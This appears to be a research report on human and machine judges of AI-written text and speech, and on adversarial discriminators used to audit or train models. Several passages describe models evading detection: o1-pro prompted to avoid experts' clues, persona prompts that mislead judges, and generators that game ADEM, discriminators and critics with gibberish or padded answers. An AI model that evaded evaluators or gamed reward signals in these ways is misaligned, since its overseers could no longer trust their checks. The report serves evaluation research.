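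In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on three language tasks and three vision tasks. They too found that models are becoming harder to tell from people.

*A moral Turing test* examined short justifications of moral and other choices. Judges identified the source with accuracy above chance but below 75%, and their verdicts depended on length, typing errors and first-person pronouns. They were also less likely to agree with a justification if they thought an AI had written it, regardless of who actually wrote it. A supervisor at the shop who rates chat quality while guessing which chats are the model's could show the same bias.

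People struggled to recognize machine text before ChatGPT. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 online workers whether a person or a machine had written stories, news articles and recipes, each cut off soon after 100 words. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when they came from GPT-3. Their explanations mostly concerned spelling, grammar and style, and they often gave the same feature as a reason for opposite verdicts. Many assumed that a machine couldn't write about human feelings, such as a pirate's wish to be at home with his family.

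Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new workers. Written advice on what to look for raised accuracy to 52%, practice on pairs of texts raised it to 53%, and three practice texts with the correct answers and explanations raised it to 55%. Only the last was significantly better than no training. The three practice texts changed what people paid attention to, since the share of comments about content rose from 25% to 50%, but three examples were too few to make them good judges.

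### Readers who are almost always right

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that people who often use language models for writing are far better than other readers at recognizing text the models wrote. They hired freelancers to read articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half from the same headlines. Four readers who didn't use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, had a balanced accuracy of about 52% on the first 60 articles. Five who often used them for writing and editing reached about 95%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

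The first of these expert readers was one of five people in a pilot study. After that reader scored nearly perfectly, the researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did similarly well. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the scores, although five expert readers are too few to show how common the skill is. The five had no special training, and nobody told them which answers were wrong.

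The experts knew which words language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic sentences and quotations that sounded alike. Only one of them noticed the repeated names, although 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained an Emily or a Sarah. Either name is unremarkable in a single article, so a reader has to remember many articles to notice the pattern.

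One expert caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude, including paraphrased ones, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model. When the researchers gave o1-pro a guide to the clues the experts used and told it to avoid them, this expert caught none of the resulting articles. Like the Finnish judges, the expert had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human. The majority vote of all five experts remained accurate because the other four relied on different clues.

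Taking a majority vote among judges improves accuracy only if most of them are right more often than not. The judges who faced GPT-4.5 with a persona were right 27% of the time. If five such judges voted independently, the majority would be right only about 13% of the time.

### Why did the readers do so much better?

The experts had more text to work with than judges in a chat. A model has far more chances to use a favourite phrase in an article of several hundred words than in a five-word reply. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* shows how much the amount of text can matter. Raters who saw only the choices that people and a model had made in economic games mostly could not tell which were the model's. Once they could also read the written reasons, they did better than chance in every game but one.

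More text doesn't by itself make judges accurate. In Russell and colleagues' study, inexperienced readers saw the same articles as the experts but barely beat guessing. In the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

The tasks also differed. In most of Russell and colleagues' tests, the model wrote an article in its usual style, whereas GPT-4.5 was playing a persona. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 lost 64% of its games. But disguise explains only part of the contrast, since four of the five experts still caught at least 87% of the o1-pro articles written to hide the model's habits.

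The right kind of experience is probably the most important factor in judges' accuracy. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and how often judges used chatbots or how much they knew about language models. People may learn little about how a chatbot writes by asking it questions, whereas editing its drafts every day draws attention to its habits. The judges in the study also received no feedback between games, so they couldn't discover that their cues were wrong.

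A short search found no live test in which such experts questioned a model given a persona prompt, though one may exist. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts and letting judges practise with feedback. The experts' advantage might shrink in a chat of short, slangy replies, which contain little of the vocabulary they rely on. But they could ask questions, which a reader of articles can't. Judges with expertise in the subject could probe for other weaknesses. Segersven and Henttonen mention a test on rock climbing in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not write convincingly about fear.

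If the shop wants human judges, its best candidates may be employees who already edit the model's drafts. It should first test each of them separately on chats whose source it knows, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. A combined score could hide that one of them has started to mistake slang for a sign of a human writer.

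## Are trained classifiers and model judges harder to fool than people?

The best machine judges are now much harder to fool than most people, at least with chat transcripts. But a machine judge that detects one kind of disguise can miss another, and some machine judges do no better than guessing.

### People and machines on the same conversations

*Inverse Turing Bench*, from June 2026, gave machine judges 557 of the games from Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests and asked them to pick the conversation with the human witness. It left out games with very short conversations. The cut-off was 50 words according to *HAL* (2026), which also selected 557 games from the same data.

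| Judge | How it decides | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | Commercial detector of AI text | 89.41% |
| DistilBERT | Small network trained on other pairs from the same games | 78.46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Language model with a prompt only | 77.92% |
| GPT-5.5 | Language model with a prompt only | 75.94% |
| People | Questioned the witnesses themselves | 54.58% |
| Word frequencies | Simple classifier trained on other pairs from the same games | 47.04% |
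| DetectGPT | Open-source detector based on word probabilities | 46.32% |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model with a prompt only | 39.86% |

With 557 pairs, the sampling error is about plus or minus four percentage points. DistilBERT, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 therefore performed roughly equally, and the word-frequency classifier and DetectGPT did no better than guessing. GPT-3.5 was wrong too often for chance to explain. Like the people who judged GPT-4.5 with a persona, it must have detected real differences but interpreted them backwards.

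DistilBERT is the closest of these judges to the shop's discriminator. The researchers split the pairs into ten parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other nine. Although it is small and old and had only about 500 labelled pairs to learn from, it matched one of the best language models of early 2026. Its input included the questioners' lines, so it could have learned from remarks such as "you're obviously a bot". It had also trained on examples from every witness model in the test, so its score doesn't show how well it would do against a new one.

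The word-frequency classifier's failure is more surprising, because a similar classifier reached 92% on the simulated shoppers that Meshi and colleagues studied. That classifier was trained on thousands of conversations, which probably explains much of the gap.

*Inverse Turing Bench* classes GPTZero and DetectGPT as token-probability models. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model's text tends to consist of tokens to which language models assign high probability. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage that keep its meaning, then measures how far the passage's probability falls. A large fall suggests that a machine wrote the original. The researchers calculated the probabilities with a small model from 2022, which may be a poor guide to what GPT-4.5 would write.

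*GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents the product of the same name as a response to problems such as cheating in skills tests and mass-produced misinformation. The product gives a text separate probabilities of being human-written, AI-written or mixed. It did slightly worse, at 86%, when it also received the questioners' lines.

Newer language models were generally better judges. GPT-4 scored 48%, GPT-5.1 up to 68% and GPT-5.5 up to 76%. Reasoning for longer before answering made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6's score, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63% with no reasoning and 58% with the most.

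### Persona prompts and ELIZA

In 271 of the 557 pairs, the machine had a persona prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 95.80% of the pairs without a persona and 59.04% of those with one. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 93.36% to 57.56%, and people's accuracy fell from 68.53% to 39.85%. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same.

On the persona pairs, reversing every human verdict would have given the right answer 60% of the time, slightly more often than Opus did. People therefore seem to have picked up about as much evidence as Opus, but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

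ELIZA had the opposite effect. Opus and GPT-5.5 caught it every time, but GPTZero was right on only 59% of the 61 ELIZA pairs, which is not significantly better than guessing. On the other 496 pairs, which all used language models, GPTZero was right about 93% of the time. *Inverse Turing Bench* concludes that GPTZero detects language models more than it detects AI in general. Its failure on ELIZA makes sense because Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's stock phrases himself, and the rest of each reply comes from the user's words.

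The shop should therefore be careful with a ready-made detector such as GPTZero. If the shop's model answered refund requests by pasting in paragraphs written by the staff, but always the wrong ones, GPTZero might well rate the chats as human. If the staff polished their replies with a language model, GPTZero might flag those replies as machine-written. A discriminator trained on the shop's own chats has a better chance of telling the two apart in both cases because it learns how the model's chats differ from the staff's.

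### Was the comparison fair?

People and machines did different tasks in this comparison. The people had five minutes to think of questions, type them and reach a verdict. The machines read the finished conversations with no time limit and benefited from any clever question a person had asked. But only the people could follow up on a suspicious answer.

The machine judges may also have had an advantage from their training data. The best judges came out after the witness models, so they may have trained on text by those witnesses, as *Inverse Turing Bench* acknowledges. Some may even have trained on the games themselves, since Jones and Bergen released the transcripts in 2025. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility is a reason to test a judge on chats that have never been public, as the shop's would be.

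The people were also ordinary students and online workers. Russell and colleagues compared five expert readers with automated detectors on the same articles, and the experts' majority vote beat almost all of the detectors. Only Pangram, a commercial detector, came close. Depending on the version, it caught 98% or 99.3% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 2% to 2.7% of the human-written ones. The experts' majority vote wrongly flagged none. GPTZero caught 85.3% of the machine-written articles.

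Russell and colleagues also gave language models a guidebook compiled from the experts' explanations. With it, GPT-4o detected as many as 78% of the machine-written articles but wrongly flagged about 11% of the human ones. Of the o1-pro articles written to avoid the experts' clues, GPT-4o with the guidebook detected 3% and GPTZero detected 47%, while the experts' majority vote detected all of them. The guidebook was evidently not enough for GPT-4o to match the experts. GPTZero resisted the persona prompt but doesn't resist every method of evading detection, although the company may have improved it since that 2025 test.

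### Text that fools people can be easy for machines

People and statistical classifiers detect different signs of machine writing, so a change that helps a model fool one can make its text easier for the other to identify. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) showed this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. At each step, GPT-2 gives every possible next token a probability, and a separate rule chooses one. The researchers compared three such rules. For each rule, they trained a BERT-based classifier on about 250,000 machine-written excerpts and as many human-written ones. They also tested university students who had first worked through ten examples together.

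| Tokens GPT-2 could choose from | Accuracy of students | Accuracy of classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 most likely | 64% | 88% |
| The most likely ones, up to a total probability of 96% | 77% | 81% |
| Any token | 71% | 79% |

When GPT-2 can choose any token, it occasionally picks a very unlikely one and writes something odd or contradictory, which people notice. Restricting it to the 40 most likely tokens prevents most of these mistakes, but the text then contains too many common words. A person can't detect that from a single excerpt, but a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of excerpts can.

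Some of the classifiers' success came from recognizing how GPT-2's excerpts began. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its first token was always one of the same 40, and a classifier could identify the source about 90% of the time from just two tokens. When every excerpt began with a token from human text, accuracy fell to about 65%.

The classifiers also did worse when the rule for choosing tokens changed. The one trained on the 40-token excerpts was right 90% of the time on new excerpts of that kind, but only 44% of the time when GPT-2 could choose any token. Training on the middle rule worked best, with at least 78% accuracy on all three. If the shop's supplier changed a setting like this one, the old discriminator might pass the new version only because that version made different errors. The shop would need to retrain the discriminator on new chats before drawing any conclusion.

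GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so the exact figures are out of date. But the persona results fit the same pattern, since the prompt that misled people had little effect on GPTZero.

### Machine judges of speech

In spoken conversation, off-the-shelf AI judges did much worse than people. *Human or Machine?* recorded 28 people talking to nine voice systems. Its test set has 142 conversations between two people, 144 between a person and a machine, and 144 that speech software synthesised from scripts. Human judges were right 73% of the time. Nine AI models that accept audio averaged 45%, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%.

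The models' average of 45% is worse than guessing because two-thirds of the test conversations involved a machine voice and most of the models tended to answer "human". GPT-4o's audio version labelled 96% of the human conversations correctly, 27% of those with a voice system and under 1% of the synthesised ones. If human and machine conversations count equally, a measure called balanced accuracy, the nine models average 49% and people 72%. SeaLLMs-Audio had the opposite bias. It came second among the nine, with 57%, because it answered "machine" most of the time, but its balanced accuracy was only 45%.

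The researchers then trained their own judge, starting from the audio model Qwen2.5-Omni, which had scored 42%. They trained it to predict human ratings of 18 features, such as rhythm, the use of fillers like "um" and excessive agreement, and a simple classifier combined the predicted ratings into a verdict. This judge was right 96% of the time, and it identified 93% of the synthesised conversations even though its training data contained none.

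Ordinary training on the labels "human" and "machine" worked far less well, raising Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy only to 57%. The resulting judge caught just 10% of the synthesised conversations. The most successful judge in the study depended on a list of named features, which a metric-free audit tries to do without. This one experiment suggests that such lists can help a judge recognise kinds of machine it wasn't trained on, but it can't establish that they are necessary.

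The judge could have relied on differences in how the conversations were recorded. Many of the human conversations came from existing collections, while the researchers recorded the voice systems in a studio. They evened out the volume and the pauses, but other traces of the studio may have remained. This explanation is less likely because the judge also succeeded with synthesised speech, which was not recorded in that studio. The judge was also right on 97% of 192 conversations from three outside collections.

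### A test in which the judge asks the questions

All the machine judges described so far received finished conversations. In the Generalized Turing Test of Mitropolsky and colleagues, the judge conducts the conversation and compares its partner with itself. Model B talks to a hidden partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or a different model, A, instructed to imitate B. B can send up to 40 questions before deciding whether its partner is a copy.

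Let s be the probability that B accepts a real copy of itself, and f the probability that it accepts the imitator. Then

probability that B is right = ½s + ½(1 − f)

advantage = probability that B is right − ½ = ½(s − f)

A passes the test against B if B's advantage is no larger than a small tolerance ε. B's probability of being right is a balanced accuracy, so the advantage can't exceed half the total variation distance between the two kinds of conversation that B's questions produce. Better questions can increase that distance.

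Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 trials with nine language models. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted copies of itself in 39 of 40 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitation in 18 of 40, an advantage of about 0.26. Claude accepted GPT-5.4's imitation in all 40 trials, so GPT-5.4 passed easily. As a judge, GPT-5.4 had an advantage of only 0.06 against Gemini's imitation. It rejected the imitation in 36 of 38 trials, but it also rejected copies of itself in 32 of 39.

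A model's overall score combined how often it fooled others with how well it judged. The ranking broadly agreed with established tests of ability, with the same models at the top, although this test has no fixed questions. Skill at this game therefore seems to go with general ability, but nine models are too few to conclude much more.

The results depended heavily on the judge. In a smaller experiment, four models took turns judging imitations of other models. Gemini accepted at most 3% of the imitations, while DeepSeek V3.2 accepted between 83% and 96%. An auditor who used only DeepSeek would have concluded that most of these models were nearly interchangeable.

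### More turns help a good judge

To measure how much questioning helps a judge, Mitropolsky and colleagues ran tests with a fixed number of turns, from one to eight. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude's success rate rose from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more. When Claude imitated Gemini, Gemini's success rate rose from 20% to 70–80% with three to five turns. Gemini fooled Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, almost every time, however many questions it asked.

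Ministral's problem was probably that it accepted nearly every model it judged, so extra answers could not help it. In the main experiment, it recognised all 25 copies of itself but caught Qwen3 32B, another smaller model, in only two of 25 trials.

These experiments covered only five pairings, with small samples. The success rates also seem to include only conversations with an imitator, so a judge that became more suspicious with each turn would show the same rise. This explanation is less likely for Claude, which recognized its own copies almost perfectly in the main experiment, where conversations usually lasted several turns.

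An imitator can benefit from asking questions too. In one variant, it could question a copy of the target before the test began. In a small experiment that fixed the number of these questions, Gemini needed only one to fool Claude every time. In other pairings, preparation made the imitation worse, apparently because the imitator exaggerated a few of the copy's habits.

### What if the judge must ignore style?

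Judges asked about matters such as the partner's identity, formatting or policies in 88.5% of the 2,817 conversations that contained a classifiable question, and about subjects such as mathematics, logic, coding or facts in 62.6%. Mitropolsky and colleagues then told the judge to ignore style and identity and to ask at least one question that tested ability. In a further version, they also told it to choose the hardest questions whose answers it could check. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 caught each imitator.

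| Imitator | No restriction | Style cues banned | Style cues banned, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 4% | 20% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96% | 28% | 60% |
| Ministral 8B | 100% | 96% | 96% |

Claude still recognised all 25 copies of itself under each ban, so it hadn't started guessing. It had evidently relied on style to catch Gemini and Qwen, but on the limits of Ministral's abilities to catch Ministral. Hard questions clearly helped Claude against Qwen, but its small recovery against Gemini could be chance. When Gemini was the judge, its success against Qwen fell from 88% under the plain ban to 60% with hard questions, so they didn't help every judge.

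The ban removes differences the shop doesn't care about, just as stripping out punctuation does for the shop's discriminator. The questioning judge still has to find the differences that matter. The shop would learn little about its refunds from questions about mathematics, so the judge would need to ask for refunds, complain and refuse the first offer. If the judge found no difference, the shop should test it on the copy of the model that offers vouchers in half of all refund chats, to see whether it detects them.

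By asking questions, a judge can also find a difference that nobody cares about. Mitropolsky and colleagues imagine a model whose copies all know a password. A judge that asks for the password will catch every imitator that hasn't had a chance to learn it, even if the imitator otherwise behaves identically. For the shop, the password might be the name of the staff canteen.

### What questioning adds to reading

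*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), an earlier paper, gives the most direct comparison between questioning witnesses and reading transcripts. It used two variations of the Turing test. In the displaced test, people read a conversation someone else had with a witness and decide whether the witness was human. In the inverted test, a language model does this instead. Both the human readers and the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were less accurate than the people who had questioned the witnesses.

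The human readers had every question and answer in front of them, so missing information can't explain why they did worse. The questioners may have done better because they could test a particular suspicion and knew what answer would confirm it. But the readers were different people, and may have been worse judges. The robot experiments of Groß and colleagues are better evidence that interaction helps, because the same discriminators became less accurate when the robot stopped responding to them.

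Reading a longer transcript does not make up for being unable to ask questions. *Inverse Turing Bench* found no simple relation between the length of a conversation and the accuracy of the judges who read it. Extra small talk may add little evidence, and may even give a persona more chances to seem consistent.

Questioning helps only if the questions are good, and language models don't always choose good ones. *When machines judge humanness* had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 4.5 question hidden partners. The models asked most often about emotions, memory and behaviour, though Jones and Bergen had found questions about human experiences among the least effective. They usually justified their verdicts by how authentic the partner's personality or feelings seemed. *When machines judge humanness* concluded that such interviews by language models are not yet a sufficient check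 on who is human.

None of these experiments had the same language model both question a witness and read another judge's conversation with it, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. For the shop, the two methods suit different problems. A discriminator that reads 2,000 stored chats can learn any difference that occurs often, but if the chatbot offers a voucher only after a customer refuses two apologies, somebody has to trigger that offer deliberately.

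The shop could combine the two by having a language model play the customer in new chats with both its model and its staff, and write each message in response to the last reply. It could then train the discriminator on these chats. The simulated customer should not be told whether it is talking to the model or to staff, or its own messages might reveal this to the discriminator.

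## What changes when judge and model are trained against each other?

The models in *Inverse Turing Bench* had no chance to learn from the judges' verdicts. In an adversarial audit, the model learns from the verdicts, and the judge learns from the model's new transcripts. This can improve the judge, but the judge can also forget what it learned earlier, or the model can find replies that fool the judge without resembling the reference.

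### Early discriminators for dialogue

Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, tested a discriminator on Smart Reply, a Google feature that suggests answers to emails. They left the reply generator unchanged and trained the discriminator on emails, half paired with the real reply and half with a generated one. It was right 62.5% of the time, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.25 between the real and generated pairs. An automatic judge was useful because privacy rules kept engineers from reading the emails.

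Nobody specified Smart Reply's weaknesses in advance, but the discriminator detected two that people had already noticed. The generated replies had the wrong mix of lengths, and too many were stock answers such as "Thank you". However, the discriminator relied too heavily on length and gave high scores to long replies even when they were incoherent. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that people would prefer a generator that fooled the discriminator.

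Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, trained the generator and the discriminator together. They measured how often the generator fooled an evaluator, and tested the evaluator on four tasks where the correct accuracy is known. For example, a perfect evaluator is right 50% of the time when both sets of replies come from people, and always right when one set consists of random replies. The evaluator missed the correct figures by an average of 19 percentage points, about twice the 9.8% rate at which the generator fooled it.

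*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) gives an example of how the rate at which a model fools an evaluator can be misleading. Drawing each word at random from the model's probabilities fooled the evaluator far more often than the other methods compared. But the evaluator was also poor at distinguishing these replies from random ones, so the high rate was probably due to its difficulty classifying them rather than their similarity to human replies.

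### ADEM, a judge that anyone could fool

Another approach was to train a network to predict how people would rate a reply. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) introduced ADEM (Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model), which scores a reply from 1 to 5 after comparing it with the conversation so far and with a person's reply. It learned from crowdworkers' ratings of Twitter conversations.

ADEM did badly on systems it had not trained on. When the researchers left one dialogue system out of the training data, the correlation between ADEM's scores and human scores was 0.36 on the full test set but only 0.03 on that system's replies. ADEM also avoided extreme scores. The researchers attributed this to squared error, which penalises a wrong extreme score heavily and so pulls predictions towards the average, much as it did with the robots' wheel speeds.

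*Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) then tested ways to fool ADEM. It used Twitter conversations whose real replies people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average. ADEM gave these replies an average of 2.75, and the same average when their word order was reversed. Repeating the other person's words scored 3.03. The reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the real reply in 87% of conversations.

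Sai and colleagues also searched 470,000 tweets for the ones that ADEM rated highest as replies to a given conversation. These tweets averaged 3.93 from ADEM, well above the real replies, but only 1.9 from human annotators. In a conversation where somebody was getting over a cold, ADEM gave 2.9 to a reply hoping that it would clear up soon and 3.9 to an offer of an autographed copy of something. A simple search was enough to find these weaknesses, without training a generator against ADEM. A model that trains on such a score for thousands of steps is effectively running a much more thorough search.

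### How a verdict becomes a reward

In a generative adversarial network for images, the generator can change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the discriminator's score. A text generator cannot change a word slightly, so researchers usually train it with reinforcement learning instead. The generator writes several replies to the same message, and the discriminator scores each one. Training makes replies with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. If four replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, so the generator learns mainly to write more replies like the last one and fewer like the first.

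The same idea works for whole sequences of actions, where it is called adversarial imitation learning. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), from DeepMind, used it to train agents that follow typed instructions in a virtual playroom, such as lifting a toy. The researchers had recorded 610,608 short episodes of pairs of people doing this. The simplest way to learn from these is to predict each human action from what came before, but errors build up because one mistake takes the agent into a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make another. Similarly, a customer-service model that copies the staff one reply at a time could quote a wrong deadline and then face an angry customer unlike any in the staff chats.

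In adversarial imitation learning, the agent acts for itself while a discriminator estimates the probability D that what it sees comes from a human episode. The agent's reward at each step is

reward = −ln(1 − D)

If a situation is four times as common in human episodes as in the agent's, the best discriminator outputs D = 0.8 and the reward is 1.61. If the ratio is reversed, D = 0.2 and the reward is 0.22. The agent therefore learns to return to situations that are typical of people. In theory, if the agent and the discriminator both play optimally, the agent's behaviour has exactly the same distribution as human behaviour.

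In practice, the discriminator can use irrelevant details to tell human training episodes from the agent's. The DeepMind researchers give the example of a discriminator that memorises the exact colour of one patch of pixels in one human episode. The agent would then be rewarded for matching that colour. To prevent this, they randomly distorted the discriminator's images and also trained it to match instructions to scenes, so that it would learn about objects rather than pixels.

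### The Adversarial Turing Test

*An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used the adversarial loop to improve the judge rather than the generator, which is also the purpose of an audit. The work used Reddit conversations, and its discriminator started as an ordinary classifier trained to tell human replies from those of DialoGPT, a dialogue model.

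Each turn of the game starts with an attack phase, in which the generator trains on the discriminator's scores until the discriminator's accuracy falls below a set threshold or the generator runs out of steps. In the defence phase, the discriminator then trains on the new replies until its accuracy is above a higher threshold or it runs out of steps. The game ends when attacks fail to push accuracy below the higher threshold for several turns in a row.

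Gao and colleagues made three changes to the usual adversarial training:

- They reset the generator to its original state before every attack. Early attackers often learned to write ungrammatical text, and a generator that had gone down this path was hard to bring back to normal sentences.
- They trained the discriminator on the attacks from all previous turns, and a defence counted as successful only if it worked against every one of them.
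- They forced the attacks to vary. Otherwise, the generator tended to find one reply that worked for almost any message. They therefore combined the discriminator's score with that of a second classifier, which had learned to tell real replies from random ones, by multiplying the two and taking the square root. A reply that ignored the message then scored badly. They also varied how much randomness the generator used in choosing words.

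After about 30 turns, the discriminator's accuracy stayed above 75% even after new attacks. The table compares it with three alternatives. "Greedy" means the model always chose the most likely next word, and "sampled" means it drew words at random according to their probabilities. The parrot repeats an earlier line of the conversation.

| Source of the machine replies | Plain classifier | Standard adversarial training | Full method without forced variety | Full method |
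|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 97.7% | 81.6% | 55.0% | 96.7% |
| DialoGPT, greedy | 80.7% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 87.7% |
| DialoGPT, sampled | 45.8% | 48.2% | 59.7% | 69.5% |
| Worst adversarial generator | 51.8% | 41.0% | 35.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-3, greedy | 69.9% | 78.0% | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-3, sampled | 46.0% | 58.9% | 54.6% | 62.6% |

Standard adversarial training made the discriminator worse than the plain classifier against three of the six sources, including the adversarial generator. It learned to detect the latest version of the generator and forgot how to detect earlier ones, like the overspecialised classifiers in the robot experiments.

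The full method did far better, but GPT-3 is its fairest test because none of the discriminators had trained on GPT-3's replies. On sampled GPT-3 text, accuracy rose only from 46.0% to 62.6%. Defending against many attacks evidently helps discriminators with a new model, though much less than it helps with the attacks themselves.

### Why nonsense can fool a discriminator

By the fifth turn, the generator had found a way to fool the discriminator. It answered "Why does anything exist?" with mock-biblical gibberish that began "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother". Any human judge would reject this, and so would the discriminator after a little training on similar examples.

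The discriminator failed because its training data contained almost no gibberish from either people or the machine. The ideal score for a reply depends on how often each of them produces it, but with so few examples, training had not pushed the score for gibberish up or down. A generator trained on the score can search for replies where it happens to be high, and most possible replies are ones that neither people nor the original model would ever write.

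A drop in the discriminator's accuracy during an attack doesn't mean that the generator has become more human. The fluency of the later attacks was a better sign of that. By turn 40, the answer to the same question began "Man, as an Buddhist, that answer is, in fact, no", which is still odd but could pass for a careless Reddit comment. If the shop runs an adversarial audit, somebody should read the chats that fool the discriminator in each round.

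### Discriminators as teachers

Researchers now use this loop to train language models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) wanted small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, whose owner sells access to its text but not to its internal probabilities. They collected its answers to about 200,000 user requests. The discriminator, which started as a copy of the small model, gave each answer a score and learned to minimise

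loss = −log σ(score of GPT-5-Chat's answer − score of the small model's answer)

where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The small model wrote eight answers to each request and trained on their scores. Before the contest began, the researchers trained both sides for one pass through the data, because a discriminator that wins too easily gives little guidance.

GPT-4o rated each answer against its own reference answer, so a score of 50 means the two are equally good. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the small models, on held-out requests from the same source, with length in tokens.

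| Model | Score | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | 329 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 50.0 | 322 |
| After learning to predict GPT-5-Chat's answers word by word | 50.6 | 319 |
| After training against the discriminator | 52.1 | 439 |

GPT-4o rated the adversarially trained model as highly as its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. But the model's answers were a third longer, so a simple word count could still distinguish it from its teacher. The extra length may have raised its score, since GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail. Human annotators also preferred the adversarially trained models, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every match-up with the other versions.

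Ye and colleagues also tested a discriminator that had stopped learning. They trained it on the small model's answers, froze it and used it as the reward. After around 300 steps, the small model was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times GPT-5-Chat's average. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

### Keeping old answers

A discriminator that trains only on a model's latest answers can forget how to penalize earlier faults. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, describe a small model that switches from inventing facts to refusing to answer. The discriminator then learns about refusals and gradually loses its ability to penalize invented facts, and the model may start inventing them again.

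Their solution was to take half of the discriminator's examples from a store of recent answers. They show that the best possible score for an answer is

score = log(probability that the teacher gives it ÷ probability that it appears among the student's examples) + a constant

Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the student currently does the reverse. The best scores for A and B then differ by log 16, or 2.77. If the student recently gave both answers equally often, and half of its examples come from that period, the difference falls to 2.01. The student still receives a higher reward for A, but the reward depends less on the student's current behavior.

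In one training run of 748 steps, the discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% in six measurements without the store and in one with it. At those points, the discriminator rated the student's answers as more typical of the teacher than the teacher's own. An auditor who stopped training at one of those points might conclude that the two models were indistinguishable.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a single language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic compares that answer with an expert's, reasons about which is the expert's, and picks one or declares a tie. The policy earns 1 point if the critic picks its answer and, in most of the experiments, 0.6 for a tie. The critic earns 1 point for picking the expert's answer and slightly more than half a point for a tie.

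The researchers tested the method on tasks where they could check the results without the critic. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a set of math problems with known answers. For poetry, GPT-5 compared the model's poem with a published one on the same theme.

| Task and model size | Learning to predict expert answers | Training against the critic | Training with an answer checker |
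|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% correct | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% correct | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion parameters | preferred to the published poem 5.9% of the time | 25.0% | – |

The policy had therefore learned more than how to get favorable verdicts from the critic, since those verdicts don't affect whether a sum is correct. But this depended on drawing half of the critic's examples from a store of past answers. Without the store, the policy cycled through a set of tricks that the critic kept forgetting. After about 300 steps, the critic's performance swung wildly, and eventually it labeled everything a tie. The smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath was 35.4% without the store and 41.3% with it.

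The critic explains its choices in words, but Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract a stable list of criteria from these explanations. The critic could also prefer very different answers at different points in training, so the features that a discriminator uses at the end of training may not be the ones that mattered earlier.

### Training on a list of human traits

*HAL* trained models on a readable score instead of a hidden one. It gave GPT-5 the conversations from Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, asked which witness was human and collected 2,735 reasons for its answers. It grouped similar reasons, reduced them to 32 statements and kept the 16 that best separated people from machines. One is "Keeps replies brief and casual without over-explaining". GPT-5 rates how well each statement fits a conversation, from 1 to 5, and the score is a weighted sum of the ratings.

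The score classified 77.12% of single conversations correctly, about the same as GPTZero on the same games. It also reached an AUROC of 0.907 on 146 conversations between doctors and patients, half of which had GPT-3.5 as the patient. GPT-3.5 is an older model, so this was probably an easier test.

The researchers then had language models write 12,600 conversations in the role of a patient, scored them, and trained seven models to prefer the higher-scoring conversation in each pair. Scores rose for all seven, as expected, since the score was also the training target. In a better test, 69 people each played a doctor and chatted with two simulated patients side by side. After training, Qwen2.5-14B received 61.8% of the available points for seeming more human, compared with 53.6% for the original version and 34.3% for GPT-4o-mini. With only 326 comparisons, luck could account for much of the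 gap between the two versions of Qwen.

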